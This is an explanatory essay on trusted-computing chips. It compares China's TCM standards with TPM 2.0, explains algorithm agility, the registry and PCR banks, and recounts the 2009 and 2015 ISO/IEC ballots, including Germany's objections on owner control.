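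Using a TCM thus requires at least as much trust as using a TPM, and users of the platform encryption key also have to trust whoever generated it. The TCM was still an improvement for Beijing, because the manufacturer and the certificate authority would both be Chinese. A foreign company that used a TCM would have the same worries about China that Beijing had about American chips.

### How far the later editions follow TPM 2.0

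The State Cryptography Administration issued a new edition of GM/T 0012 in December 2020, and it took effect in July 2021. China had voted for TPM 2.0 five years before the new edition was issued, and the edition's commands follow TPM 2.0 so closely that they were almost certainly derived from it.

The new prefix, `TCM2_`, is the least of the evidence. More telling is the way the chip starts and stops. The 2012 version had `TCM_Startup` and a separate command to save the chip's state. The 2020 edition has `TCM2_Startup` and `TCM2_Shutdown`, each with the option CLEAR or STATE, and the combination determines what the chip remembers:

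- After a shutdown with CLEAR, or no shutdown command at all, a startup with CLEAR returns every variable to its initial value.
- After a shutdown with STATE, a startup with CLEAR resets the PCRs and the platform's control switches but keeps the other saved values.
- After a shutdown with STATE, a startup with STATE also keeps the PCRs and the platform's control switches, except for two called `phEnable` and `phEnableNV`.

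TPM 2.0 has the same three sequences and the same two exceptions. The names of the switches also show that the Chinese edition borrowed from TPM 2.0. In `phEnable`, "ph" stands for "platform hierarchy", a TPM 2.0 term for the set of keys and controls that the computer's maker manages. According to its revision history, the Trusted Computing Group added `phEnableNV` in revision 99 so that a computer could switch non-volatile storage on or off independently of that hierarchy. The Chinese edition uses both abbreviations unchanged.

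The table of contents is further evidence of this. It divides the commands into 20 groups, from startup, testing and sessions to context management and non-volatile storage. The order matches that of the TPM 2.0 command volume, which has a few more groups, such as those for command audit and clocks. One of the shared groups covers "enhanced authorisation", TPM 2.0's system of policies, under which a key can require a combination of conditions instead of a single password. Enhanced authorisation replaces the simple protocol that the Chinese designers created for the first TCM.

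The 2023 edition of GM/T 0011, in force since June 2024, extends the convergence to the chip's internal structure. It describes primary seeds, secret values that never leave the TCM and from which the chip derives the keys at the top of each hierarchy. If a seed changes, the objects derived from it stop working. TPM 2.0 introduced this design, which neither TPM 1.2 nor the first TCM had. The edition also adopts TPM 2.0's term "attestation key", equating it with the older platform identity key, and its defence against forged reports, in which the chip starts every report it generates with a special value.

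The Chinese texts take their structure from TPM 2.0 but are still not a translation of it. Both editions list only Chinese standards as normative references, the documents that an implementer has to follow. The lists include SM2, SM3 and SM4 but not RSA, SHA-256 or AES, and they leave out all TCG documents and the international edition of the TPM specification. A correction that the TCG makes to TPM 2.0 will therefore reach the TCM only if Chinese drafters copy it.

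Both editions also retain older material. The 2020 edition takes its definition of a TCM from the 2013 national standard and so still defines it as a hardware module. The 2023 edition keeps the storage master key, which has no obvious place in a design with several hierarchies, and stray references to the platform encryption key. Anyone building a chip from these texts would have to decide how the older and newer concepts fit together.

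Common groups and names also don't guarantee that one driver could control both chips. Software identifies commands and algorithms by number and sends its data in exact formats, so the numbers and formats would have to match as well. The editions do show that a developer who knows TPM 2.0 could learn the newer TCM quickly. A chipmaker could probably also reuse much of one design for the other, which would have been much harder with the TCM of 2012.

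### The Trusted Platform Control Module

China has also developed the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), which starts before the main processor, checks its firmware and can act on the result, whereas a TPM passively records what the computer starts. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a version for Kunpeng servers that runs in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that controls the server's power and is the first component to start. The controller measures the firmware and bootloader, using a separate TCM chip for the cryptography, and compares the results with stored reference values before the main processor may run. It then continues monitoring with the help of an agent in the operating system. If the TPCM detects a violation, it can stop a process, block a module from loading, disable a processor core or restart the server. Huawei, which has a commercial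 interest in the design, claims that it closes a gap of hundreds of milliseconds in which an attacker could tamper with the machine. The owner has to trust a TPCM more than a TPM, because a malicious TPCM can shut down the server, whereas the risk from a malicious TPM is a false report about it. Anyone who gains control of the TPCM's reference values or policies can also shut down the server.

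## How TPM 2.0 lets the algorithms be replaced

TPM 1.2 and the first TCM were each written around particular algorithms, so a new algorithm required new commands, a new chip and new software. TPM 2.0 instead gives every algorithm a number, attaches that number to the data that depends on the algorithm, and leaves the choice of algorithms to separate documents and to the manufacturer. The TCG calls this algorithm agility.

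### SHA-1, RSA and the size of a key

Work on TPM 2.0 began after the 2005 attack on SHA-1, which made it easier to find two inputs with the same hash, known as a collision. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) published a white paper that catalogued every use of SHA-1 in TPM 1.2 and assessed how the attack affected them. The attack did not break the chip, because in a collision the attacker chooses both inputs, whereas disguising an altered bootloader as an existing one requires matching a hash that is already fixed, which is much harder. But attacks on hash functions improve with time. NIST, the American standards institute, began to phase out SHA-1, also in 2005, and the TCG's working group set out to make the hash function replaceable.

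Even that limited aim required a new design because of how TPM 1.2 stored keys. It used RSA to encrypt each key kept on disk with a "parent" key, and a 2,048-bit RSA key can encrypt at most 256 bytes in one step. According to Osborn and Challener, the designers saved space by encrypting only one of the two large prime numbers that make up an RSA private key. The product of the two primes is public, so when the chip loaded the key again, it divided the product by the decrypted prime to recover the other.

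The encrypted data also included a hash. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes where SHA-1 produces 20, and the extra 12 bytes made the data too large for one RSA step. Cutting the SHA-256 output down to 20 bytes would have made the data fit but removed much of the added strength.

TPM 2.0 encrypts stored keys with a symmetric cipher, which can handle data of any length. Chen and Urian (2016), in *Algorithm Agility*, give the structure, which in slightly simplified form is

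`stored key = E || public part || MAC(mk, E || name)`, with `E = Enc(ek, private part)`

The chip derives both secrets, ek and mk, from the parent key. MAC is a keyed hash, like the HMAC in TPM 1.2, so the chip can detect changes to the stored key. The size of the private part no longer matters, so the same structure can hold an RSA key, a P-256 key or an SM2 key. The designers made this change to stop relying on SHA-1, but it also made the Chinese algorithms easier to support.

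Confidence in RSA was also falling. Researchers factored a 768-bit RSA key in 2009, and Osborn and Challener reported that cryptographers disagreed about the strength of the 2,048-bit keys in TPM 1.2. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is roughly as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key. Chen and Urian recall that the industry expected to move to elliptic curves while much of the world's infrastructure still used RSA, so a chip would need to support both for some years.

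### How much China's demand weighed

According to Chen and Urian, the views held in 2005 included two political points, that "different geographies want different algorithms to be available" and that "nobody trusts anybody else's algorithms". Chen contributed to the specification while at Hewlett-Packard, so this is partly an insider's account, though it dates from eleven years later. In their slides, Chen and Urian do not say which countries wanted different algorithms. They mention China only later, as an example of a market for which manufacturers can add algorithms, alongside banks that want Triple DES.

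Osborn and Challener give China a smaller role. Their 2013 article explains algorithm agility through the weaknesses of SHA-1 and RSA before it mentions the Chinese algorithms. They also wrote that Western encryption was illegal in China. That overstates the rules, since a certified Chinese chip could apparently offer international algorithms too, but Challener was one of the chairs of the TPM working group, so it shows what at least one senior designer thought was at stake. SM2, SM3 and SM4 were in the first public draft of TPM 2.0, but TCG members were still debating in 2013 whether to keep them in the final version. That would be odd if the main purpose of the redesign had been to satisfy China.

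The dates also support this. The Trusted Computing Group began work in 2005, five years before China published SM3. Its 2019 edition lists roughly 100 contributors. Four worked for the Chinese companies Nationz and Lenovo, four for the US Department of Defense and 18 for Microsoft. Headcount is a poor measure of influence, but the list shows that Chinese companies took part in the drafting and did not dominate it.

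The weakness of SHA-1 would probably have led the TCG to adopt some form of algorithm agility even without China's demands. But replacing a weak algorithm takes only one successor, and states that distrust each other's algorithms need several to stay in use indefinitely. Their demand probably strengthened the case for a general design over a single switch to SHA-256, and it explains why the draft included the Chinese algorithms.

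Russia's experience shows that demand was not enough. According to Osborn and Challener, Russia banned TPMs and had published its own algorithms, but its standards left out some critical parameters, presumably so that only the government would know the most secure choices. Different companies could therefore implement the same algorithm in incompatible ways, and the TCG had no single version to adopt. China, by contrast, had published complete descriptions. Ten years later, the TCG's list of algorithms still contained no Russian ones.

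### The registry

That list is the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023). It gives each algorithm a 16-bit number, written here in hexadecimal with the prefix 0x, and numbers elliptic curves separately.

| Algorithm or curve | Function | Number | Class in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Hashing | 0x000B | TCG Standard |
| SM3 | Hashing | 0x0012 | Assigned |
| AES | Symmetric encryption | 0x0006 | TCG Standard |
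| SM4 | Symmetric encryption | 0x0013 | Assigned |
| ECDSA | Signatures | 0x0018 | TCG Standard |
| SM2 | Signatures, encryption, key exchange | 0x001B | Assigned |
| P-256 | Curve | 0x0003 | TCG Standard |
| SM2 curve | Curve | 0x0020 | Assigned |

An algorithm is a "TCG Standard" if at least one TCG specification makes it mandatory, and "Assigned" if it only has a number. All the Chinese algorithms are Assigned, but so are SHA-512, SHA-3, the Japanese cipher Camellia and the German Brainpool curves. The classes don't rate security either, since SHA-1 was still a TCG Standard eighteen years after the attack that prompted the redesign.

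The Trusted Computing Group says that it adds algorithms to its registry according to its members' needs, does not analyse them itself, and does not endorse the ones it lists. This makes the registry easier for rival governments to accept. An American agency can support a specification that includes an identifier for SM3 without vouching for SM3, and a Chinese agency can do the same with AES.

The registry is separate from the main specification, so the TCG can add an algorithm without revising the specification itself. The TCG still decides which algorithms get a number. A manufacturer could build a working chip using a number it invented, but other companies' software would not recognize it.

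### Labels and names

To have the chip create an SM2 signing key, a program uses `TPM2_Create`, the same command as for any other key. It sends a template that specifies an elliptic-curve key, curve 0x0020, signature method 0x001B and hash 0x0012. To sign with the key, it uses `TPM2_Sign`, as it would for RSA or ECDSA. The chip returns the signature with the number 0x001B attached, so the recipient can tell how to check it.

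Chen and Urian contrast this with a "naïve" design in which each algorithm has its own commands. Such a specification would grow with every new algorithm, and chips with different algorithms would need different software. The older chips worked roughly this way, with `TPM_SHA1Start` in TPM 1.2 and `TCM_SM3Start` in the first TCM.

TPM 2.0 also has to identify the keys themselves. It gives each key a name, computed as

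`name = n || H_n(public area)`

where n is the number of the hash function that the creator chose for the key, and the public area contains the public key and its properties. The name of a key that uses SM3 therefore consists of 0x0012 followed by a 32-byte SM3 hash.

TPM 2.0 names each key using the hash function its creator chose, so a broken hash function endangers only the keys that use it. If a chip named every key with SHA-1, an attacker who could find suitable SHA-1 collisions might create two keys with the same name, obtain approval for one and use the other, even if both were strong SM2 keys. The chip also uses the chosen hash function for the key's authorisation and for the integrity of what the key encrypts or signs, and Osborn and Challener note that the creator cannot mix hash functions at this level.

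Software has to check what a particular chip supports before it sends a template. `TPM2_GetCapability` returns lists of the chip's algorithms, curves and commands. A program can look for SM3's identifier, 0x0012, in the algorithm list and use SHA-256 if it is missing.

### PCR banks and primary keys

A PCR holds the output of a hash function, so one register cannot serve both SHA-256 and SM3. TPM 2.0 therefore groups its PCRs into banks, each using one hash function. If a chip has a SHA-256 bank and an SM3 bank, each bank has its own PCR 0, PCR 1 and so on.

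The computer's firmware can turn banks on and off with the command `TPM2_PCR_Allocate`. The change takes effect when the TPM next initialises. The computer then has to start afresh instead of resuming a saved state, because the new bank has no record of earlier events. `TPM2_GetCapability` must report every allocated bank but may report others, so software has to check that a listed bank contains registers.

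Keys raise a different problem. A chip would soon run out of space if it permanently stored an endorsement key for every algorithm and key length. It instead derives these and the other top-level keys, called primary keys, from a seed when it needs them:

`primary key = KDF(seed, template)`

A key derivation function (KDF) always produces the same key from the same seed and template, and a different key if the template specifies a different algorithm. A firmware update that added SM2 to an existing chip could therefore give it an SM2 endorsement key without a new seed. The TCG recommends that updates preserve the seeds but does not require it. The chip would also need a new certificate, because the old one covers only the old key.

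The chip restricts how users can combine algorithms below a primary key. If a key protects other keys and cannot move to another TPM, it must use the same algorithms as its parent. A user who starts with SHA-256 and AES therefore cannot switch to SM3 and SM4 partway down the chain. Keys that protect no other keys may use any supported algorithms. An SM2 signing key can therefore have an AES parent, but anyone who broke AES could then recover the signing key from the disk. A user who wants to depend only on Chinese algorithms has to start with a primary key that uses them.

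### The library and the PC profile

The main TPM 2.0 specification is a "library". The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* explains that the library defines everything a TPM can do, while a profile specifies which commands and algorithms are mandatory or optional on one type of device. Cars and phones can have different profiles from PCs.

According to the registry, the library requires every TPM to implement only two of the numbered entries. One is a type of object for keyed hashes and other data, and the other is a "null" entry that means no algorithm. A useful chip also needs a hash function and ciphers, but the library does not require SHA-256, RSA or AES. A manufacturer could choose SM2, SM3 and SM4 instead and still conform to the library.

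The same chip would fail the PC profile. Chen and Urian list the algorithms that were mandatory in 2016: RSA, elliptic-curve encryption and signatures, an elliptic-curve scheme for anonymous signatures, SHA-1, SHA-256, HMAC and AES. The TCG revises the profile's tables, so the list may have changed since then, but in 2023 the registry still classed SHA-256 and AES, and none of the Chinese algorithms, as mandatory in at least one TCG specification. A chip that supports both families can satisfy the profile, because the profile sets only a minimum and allows additional algorithms.

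A software company can assume that every TPM that meets the PC profile has SHA-256, but if it needs SM3 it has to check each model. China's algorithms have identifiers in TPM 2.0, but there is no guarantee that manufacturers will implement them. China could in principle write its own profile that required SM2, SM3 and SM4 and left out the other algorithms. The 2020 edition of the TCM standard does something similar, but as a separate specification.

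### One start-up, two verifiers

For example, a laptop's TPM might support both families and have a SHA-256 bank and an SM3 bank. The laptop runs firmware F and then bootloader B. As in the earlier example, one register records F and B, and it starts at zero in each bank.

The SHA-256 register goes through the values

`P1 = SHA256(0 || SHA256(F))`

`P2 = SHA256(P1 || SHA256(B))`

and the SM3 register through

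`Q1 = SM3(0 || SM3(F))`

`Q2 = SM3(Q1 || SM3(B))`

P2 and Q2 are both 32 bytes long, but nobody can calculate one from the other. The code that measures B has to compute both hashes. It then sends SHA256(B) with the label 0x000B and SM3(B) with the label 0x0012 in a single command. The log also records both hashes.

Two servers now want to check the laptop. Verifier A, in Frankfurt, accepts only SHA-256 and ECDSA on P-256. Verifier B, in Shanghai, accepts only SM3 and SM2. Each sends its own nonce, N_A or N_B. The TPM builds two reports, shown here without details such as the clock:

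`R_A = header || signing key's identity || N_A || "SHA-256 bank" || SHA256(P2)`

`R_B = header || signing key's identity || N_B || "SM3 bank" || SM3(Q2)`

It signs R_A with a P-256 attestation key and R_B with an SM2 attestation key. Verifier A checks the ECDSA signature and its nonce, recalculates P2 from the SHA-256 entries in the log, and compares the hash of the result with the one in the report. Verifier B does the same with SM2, SM3 and Q2. A break of either hash algorithm would not affect the verifier that uses the other.

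Each verifier also needs a list of acceptable measurements. If a computer maker publishes only SHA-256 hashes of its firmware, verifier B can't use them, because it needs SM3 hashes of the same files. Someone with access to the original files has to compute the SM3 hashes.

The certificates are a separate matter. The chip derives two endorsement keys from one seed:

`EK_A = KDF(seed, P-256 template)`

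`EK_B = KDF(seed, SM2 template)`

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Register value | P2 | Q2 |
| Signature on the report | ECDSA on P-256 | SM2 |
| Certificate for the attestation key | From an authority that A trusts, signed with ECDSA | From an authority that B trusts, signed with SM2 |
| Certificate for the endorsement key | Covers EK_A and leads to a root key that A trusts | Covers EK_B and leads to a root key that B trusts |
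| Trusted without proof | The seed, the chip's circuits and firmware, and the laptop's first firmware | The same |

An SM2 signature on the report doesn't help verifier B if an RSA root key signed the endorsement certificate, because B would still have to accept RSA. The whole chain has to use SM2. The chipmaker could set up a second root key that uses SM2, or a Chinese authority could issue the certificates. The authority would need to confirm that EK_B belonged to a genuine chip, either by relying on the manufacturer's records or by taking part in production.

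The last row of the table is the same for both verifiers because a manufacturer with a copy of the seed could compute both EK_A and EK_B. Algorithm agility lets the verifiers trust different algorithms on the same hardware, but verifier B is still just as dependent on the hardware's manufacturer.

### Incompatible chips and the burden of testing

Two chips can both conform to the library and have hardly any algorithms in common. The ISO/IEC edition (2015) permits five hash functions: SHA-1, SHA-256, SHA-384, SHA-512 and SM3. A manufacturer could support any combination of at least one, which makes 31 possibilities before counting ciphers, signatures and curves. Profiles reduce the variety within one type of device, but programs still have to handle the optional parts. The specification has a command for switching a chip between sets of algorithms, `TPM2_SetAlgorithmSet`, but the TCG explains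 that most of its behaviour depends on the vendor.

Different algorithms can also share a name. Chen and Urian found four incompatible versions of the elliptic-curve Schnorr signature, one each in the ISO/IEC signature standard, the ISO/IEC edition of the TPM specification, a German guideline and a new TCG proposal. A registry number prevents this confusion only if it points to one exact definition. The registry refers to Chinese national standards for SM2 and SM4, and to the ISO/IEC hash-function standard for SM3.

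Each added algorithm needs its own code or circuits, which must be tested. Even closely related signature methods, such as ECDSA and SM2, share little of their implementation in a TPM, according to Chen and Urian, who also found it difficult to measure TPM performance meaningfully. Microsoft says testing is easier because most of the TPM 2.0 specification is written in a subset of C and its interface is defined in machine-readable tables. A tester can therefore compare a chip's output with that of a reference program. This comparison will detect an incorrect SM2 signature, but not a chip that leaks its SM2 key through its power consumption, so each algorithm in each product still needs security testing.

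For a company that sells only in Europe, supporting SM2, SM3 and SM4 adds these costs but brings in few customers. The PC profile does not require these algorithms, so leaving them out is cheaper.

### Downgrades and empty banks

A chip that supports several algorithms also lets an attacker choose the weakest one that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier prefers SHA-256 but still accepts reports from the SHA-1 bank to support old laptops. An attacker writes a harmless driver and a malicious one with the same SHA-1 hash, and gets the harmless one approved. The attacker then installs the malicious driver and has the laptop report only its SHA-1 bank. The register value is correct and the signature is genuine, so the verifier accepts the report. It would detect the difference if it required the SHA-256 bank.

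The TPM accurately labels the report as coming from the SHA-1 bank, so the verifier can defend itself by refusing such reports. The chip cannot make this decision because it does not rank algorithms. Osborn and Challener observe that people do not necessarily agree about an algorithm's strength, and American and Chinese authorities may well disagree about each other's algorithms. Instead, a user can get proof from the TPM of all the keys above a given key, and so find the weakest algorithm that protects it.

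An empty bank is a more serious danger. Suppose the laptop's SM3 bank is active, but its firmware was written for markets outside China and records measurements only in SHA-256. After start-up, the SHA-256 register holds P2 and the SM3 register still holds zero. Malicious software that has replaced the bootloader can now extend the SM3 register itself. It takes SM3(F) and SM3(B) from a clean laptop's log and sends them to the TPM in the right order, which produces Q2. Verifier B receives a correctly signed report that the laptop is clean, while verifier A sees that the bootloader has changed.

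The TPM works as specified during the attack. It records what software sends to it and cannot detect that the first two measurements came too late. The firmware has to prevent the attack by extending every active bank or turning off the banks it cannot fill. The firmware can instead send the component itself to the TPM, which computes the hashes for all the banks, but a small chip does this slowly. A buyer who wants SM3 attestation therefore has to check the computer's firmware as well as the algorithms its TPM supports.

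### Post-quantum algorithms

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA, ECDSA and SM2 by solving the mathematical problems they depend on. The next change of algorithms therefore affects both China and the United States.

In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) released version 185 of the library, which adds two NIST-standardised algorithms designed to withstand quantum attacks. ML-KEM can protect secrets sent to an endorsement key, and ML-DSA can sign reports with an attestation key (TCG, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026).

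Adding ML-DSA required more than new numbers in the registry. A TPM normally signs a short hash, but ML-DSA in the new library signs the whole message, so the TCG added commands that accept a long message in pieces. ML-DSA signatures are also much larger, at 2,420 bytes or more compared with 64 for ECDSA on P-256, and the new PC profile, version 1.07, expands one of the interfaces between the computer and the chip to carry more data. SM2 had also needed more than a registry number, and the TCG added functions for SM2 encryption only after the 2015 edition, on a proposal from its members in Greater China. Replacing an algorithm is easiest when the new one takes the same kinds of input and produces the same kinds of output as the old one.

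Chips already in use present another difficulty. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) uses "PQC-ready" only for TPMs that meet profile 1.07, and "PQC-upgradable" for those that can reach that level through a secure firmware update. The update process must also resist quantum attacks, because an attacker who could forge an update's signature could install any firmware. As of August 2026, the group's certification programme could not yet certify chips against the new profile. The latest ISO/IEC edition of the standard dates from 2015, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page, so it does not include the new algorithms.

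In February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers that would resist quantum attacks. If China adopts different algorithms from NIST's, the TCG will face much the same question as it did with SM2, SM3 and SM4. It could give the new algorithms numbers once China had published complete descriptions, and the PC profile could list them as optional. A chip that offered only the Chinese algorithms would not be PQC-ready under the TCG's definition, just as a chip with only SM2, SM3 and SM4 does not meet the ordinary profile.

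The change may be harder than the last one, because a TPM is a small chip and the old algorithms will not disappear at once. While older verifiers remain in use, a single TPM for both markets might have to support RSA and P-256, SM2, NIST's post-quantum algorithms and China's, with a separate certificate chain for each family.

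## The votes on ISO/IEC 11889

The TCG could publish TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0 without outside approval, and manufacturers could build either chip from its documents. A vote at ISO and IEC gave the specifications a formal standing that an industry consortium cannot confer. When TPM 1.2 became an international standard, the TCG's president, Scott Rotondo, argued that the new status would protect development investments and help the market grow (Trusted Computing Group, 2009).

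### The PAS procedure

International standards usually start with committees of national experts, who may spend years drafting them. An organisation that already has a finished document can use the shorter "publicly available specification" (PAS) procedure. National bodies, the members that represent countries in ISO and IEC, then vote on the document.

ISO and IEC run the procedure for information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. Only organisations with PAS submitter status may use it. In 2007 the Trusted Computing Group set up a liaison with a working group of SC 27, JTC 1's security subcommittee. It became a PAS submitter in 2008, and its first standard followed in May 2009.

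Under the foreword to that standard (ISO/IEC, 2009), a text needs approval by at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote, so abstentions do not count. If 28 countries vote and seven of them say no, the text passes with exactly 75%. ISO (2026) describes two ballots for its standards in general, one on a draft and one to confirm the final draft, both with the same threshold. No country has a veto, so neither China nor the United States could have stopped a TPM standard alone.

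The TCG remains responsible for maintaining the text after ISO and IEC adopt it. JTC 1's guide to the procedure, which Germany cited in its comments on TPM 2.0, requires the submitter to respond to problems that implementers and national bodies raise. When the standard comes up for review, within five years, the submitter must also recommend whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. But the submitter decides on changes under its own rules, and the guide has no provision for the minor corrections and amendments that JTC 1's subcommittees make to their own standards.

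A national body that dislikes one command can therefore comment or vote against the whole text, but it cannot rewrite the command. A member of the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) can propose a change while the group is still drafting. Government agencies can join the TCG as well as companies, and US Department of Defense staff contributed to TPM 2.0. A state that wants to shape the TPM has more to gain from joining the TCG, or from working through member companies, than from its vote at ISO.

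### The 2009 ballot

The first ballot was on revision 103 of TPM 1.2. The TCG's three volumes became Parts 2 to 4 of ISO/IEC 11889, and a new overview became Part 1. The text must have reached the 75% threshold, because ISO and IEC published it, but the TCG's announcement doesn't include a vote count or the names of any countries.

So the announcement does not establish whether China's national body voted for TPM 1.2, voted against it or abstained, let alone why. A fuller record of the ballot may exist. A vote against would have been easy to explain, since China was developing the TCM and TPM 1.2 could not accommodate Chinese algorithms. China was also in a poor position to ask for changes, because it had not yet published SM3. But a national body can approve a standard that its country does not intend to use.

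The announcement provides no evidence that China voted against the standard in 2009, so it does not show that SM2, SM3 and SM4 turned China from an opponent of the TPM into a supporter in the 2015 vote.

### The Greater China Regional Forum

On 14 December 2009, seven months after the first standard appeared, the Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced a Greater China Regional Forum at an event in Beijing. The forum was for members in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and a similar one already existed in Japan. It would define requirements specific to the region and provide technical input on the group's standards. Members could hold discussions in local languages and time zones, and the forum would translate white papers into Chinese and work with universities.

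The announcement cited "tremendous market demand" in the region. It did not mention China's licensing rules.

The forum gave Chinese companies a regular way to take part in drafting, when changes are easiest to make. It had no vote at ISO and did not represent the Chinese government. It has lasted, and the TCG's website still listed a Greater China work group in 2026.

### The 2015 ballot

The TCG submitted TPM 2.0 to JTC 1 in 2014. National bodies commented on the draft that autumn, and on 29 June 2015 the group announced that the text had passed its final ballot. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 national bodies that voted yes:

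- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia and South Korea
- **Africa and the Middle East:** Ghana, Lebanon, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates
- **North America:** Canada and the United States
- **Europe:** Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom

The announcement does not give the number of votes against or abstentions. With 23 votes in favour, the standard could have passed with up to seven against, because 23 of 30 is just under 77%, while 23 of 31 falls short of the required 75%. If China and the United States had both voted no, with no other votes against, 21 of 23 votes, or 91%, would still have been in favour. Their agreement was politically striking, but the standard would probably have passed without it.

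The announcement does not give China's reasons either. Algorithm agility is the obvious explanation, since the new text had room for China's algorithms and the first standard did not. But Russia also voted yes, even though it had reportedly banned TPMs and its algorithms had no TCG numbers. Support for its own algorithms may have made approval easier for China, but not every state with a restrictive policy required such support.

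Germany is not on the announcement's list of countries that voted yes, and neither are India, Brazil and Spain. A missing country may have voted no, abstained or not voted, so the list shows only that Germany did not vote yes. Germany's objections of the previous autumn are much better documented.

### Germany's objection to losing control

In most of its comments on the draft, dated 8 October 2014, Germany asked for the document to be withdrawn. The comments rely on a federal government paper of August 2012 about trusted computing and secure boot, which lets a computer start only approved software. In that paper, the government called for owners to have complete control of their devices, to choose which functions they use, and to receive the TPM switched off. Germany considered the 2009 standard compatible with these demands, but not TPM 2.0.

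A new laptop with a TPM 2.0 comes with the chip already on, and the firmware and operating system can use it before the buyer has agreed to anything. TPM 2.0 divides control among several hierarchies, each with its own keys and its own authorisation value, which works like a password. Whoever has the value controls the hierarchy. The platform hierarchy belongs to the manufacturer's firmware. The owner's hierarchy belongs to the buyer in principle, but under the draft the operating system was expected to set the value for the buyer.

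Germany complained that this was only a hint, because the draft did not specify who should hold the value. It also objected that firmware or the operating system could overrule the owner at any time, for example by deleting keys. The draft let the manufacturer decide whether and how a buyer could turn the chip off completely.

Germany connected these details to its own law. In 2008 its constitutional court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, and Germany warned that it might be difficult or even impossible to build a compliant computer around TPM 2.0. It also warned that German government computers could come under "alien control". The TCG had justified the new design by saying that corporate IT departments needed to manage TPMs remotely. Germany found this implausible because those departments act for the company that owns the machines, so they already have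 the owner's rights.

Algorithm agility does not address this objection. If Germany had added its own algorithms to the chip, the laptop's firmware would still have controlled the platform hierarchy. China had at least as much reason to worry, because foreign companies supplied much of the software on its computers too. It may have worried less about the standard's text because its certification rules already kept uncertified foreign chips out of important systems, whereas Germany relied more on the standard to guarantee what a TPM would do.

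### Loose conformity

The draft required a compliant TPM to implement only the commands marked as mandatory, and profiles would specify the rest. Germany called the standard non-binding for this reason and pointed out that a manufacturer could leave out commands an owner needed to control the chip.

The draft set no minimum length for RSA keys, though it recommended at least 2,048 bits and strongly discouraged keys below 1,024 bits. It still allowed the SHA-1 hash function. Germany expected some manufacturers to keep using SHA-1, since the standard did not forbid it and moving to a better hash function takes work.

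Another complaint concerned direct anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. The 2009 standard required every compliant chip to offer it, but TPM 2.0 made it optional. The change mattered less for PCs than the comments suggest, because the PC profile still required an anonymous signature scheme in 2016. However, the TCG alone controls that profile, so the requirement was no longer part of the international standard.

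Germany made a similar proposal. It suggested profiles for general-purpose computers, including at least one with guarantees as strong as those of TPM 1.2, and wanted SC 27's experts on security evaluation to specify the requirements. Germany also wanted ISO to publish security requirements for certifying such chips under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

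Some of this looseness, the freedom to choose algorithms, was needed for a text that both China and the United States could approve. But the commands for switching the chip off or taking control of it involve no national algorithm. The TCG could have made those commands mandatory without favoring either family of algorithms, so algorithm agility does not explain why it left that choice to manufacturers.

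### Too little say for national bodies

The remaining comments concern the procedure. JTC 1's rules call for a review of each standard within five years, and Germany objected that the TCG had submitted a replacement for the 2009 edition without such a review. In Germany's view, this alone disqualified the draft as a revision. The new text was also far longer and more complex than the old one, and Germany argued that a fast-track vote left national bodies no time to consult properly.

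Germany went further and questioned whether the TCG should remain a PAS submitter. It accused the group of not being open enough with its own members or SC 27 while developing TPM 2.0, and of failing to keep the cryptography in the 2009 standard up to date. A German expert committee had sent technical comments in 2012 and now asked for a new discussion to establish whether the TCG had taken them into account.

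This criticism is consistent with the rules of the procedure. The TCG decides on changes, so a national body that feels ignored can do little except vote against the text. Under the 75% rule, one country's vote cannot block the text unless others also reject it.

### The replies

Neither the TCG nor Microsoft mentioned Germany's comments when they welcomed the result in June 2015, but their statements partly answer them. Joerg Borchert, then the TCG's president, hoped that the wide support reflected recognition that TPM 2.0 was critical to "modern security and privacy challenges". Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) describes the TCG's process as inclusive and says that public review and consultation made the specification completely transparent. It also recommends the PAS route as a template for future security standards.

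These claims contradict Germany's account of the process. Microsoft was not neutral, since it had edited the specification and was building Windows around it. Neither was Germany, which complained partly that the TCG had not followed its advice. The TCG could also have offered public review without meaningful consultation.

On owner control, Microsoft noted only that the hardware requirements for Windows 10 let organisations tailor their use of TPM 2.0. The Trusted Computing Group gave a fuller defence in 2020, though it did not present it as an answer to Germany. It said that all of a chip's commands are always available, so developers can rely on them wherever there is a TPM. It also said that firmware can use the chip even if the operating system doesn't support it, and that nobody has to prepare the chip before first use.

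These are the same features that Germany criticised, described as advantages, and both descriptions are accurate. If buyers must find and switch on a security function, it will go unused on many computers, and software companies will hesitate to depend on it. If it is always on, owners can't choose whether to use it. Which matters more depends on whether one fears careless owners or overbearing suppliers, and one cannot decide that from the technical text.

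The published standard largely concedes the point about conformity. The ISO/IEC (2015) summary puts assurance levels out of scope and acknowledges that this "limits the guarantees" the standard provides. Leaving them out also lets manufacturers adapt the design to many kinds of device.

### What changed after the vote

ISO and IEC published TPM 2.0 as ISO/IEC 11889:2015 on 15 December 2015 and issued a corrected version in April 2016 (ISO/IEC, 2015). The standard still included SHA-1 among its permitted hash functions.

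Germany had also asked the TCG to keep maintaining the 2009 edition. A new edition normally replaces the old one, but according to ISO's page for the 2015 text, the previous edition "exceptionally remains valid until 2025". ISO confirmed the older edition in February 2017, fourteen months after its successor appeared. The page gives no reason for the exception, which could reflect the German request or the large number of TPM 1.2 chips still in use. By 2026 the catalogue entry for *ISO/IEC 11889-2* (2009) from DIN, Germany's national standards body, marked that part of the old standard as withdrawn.

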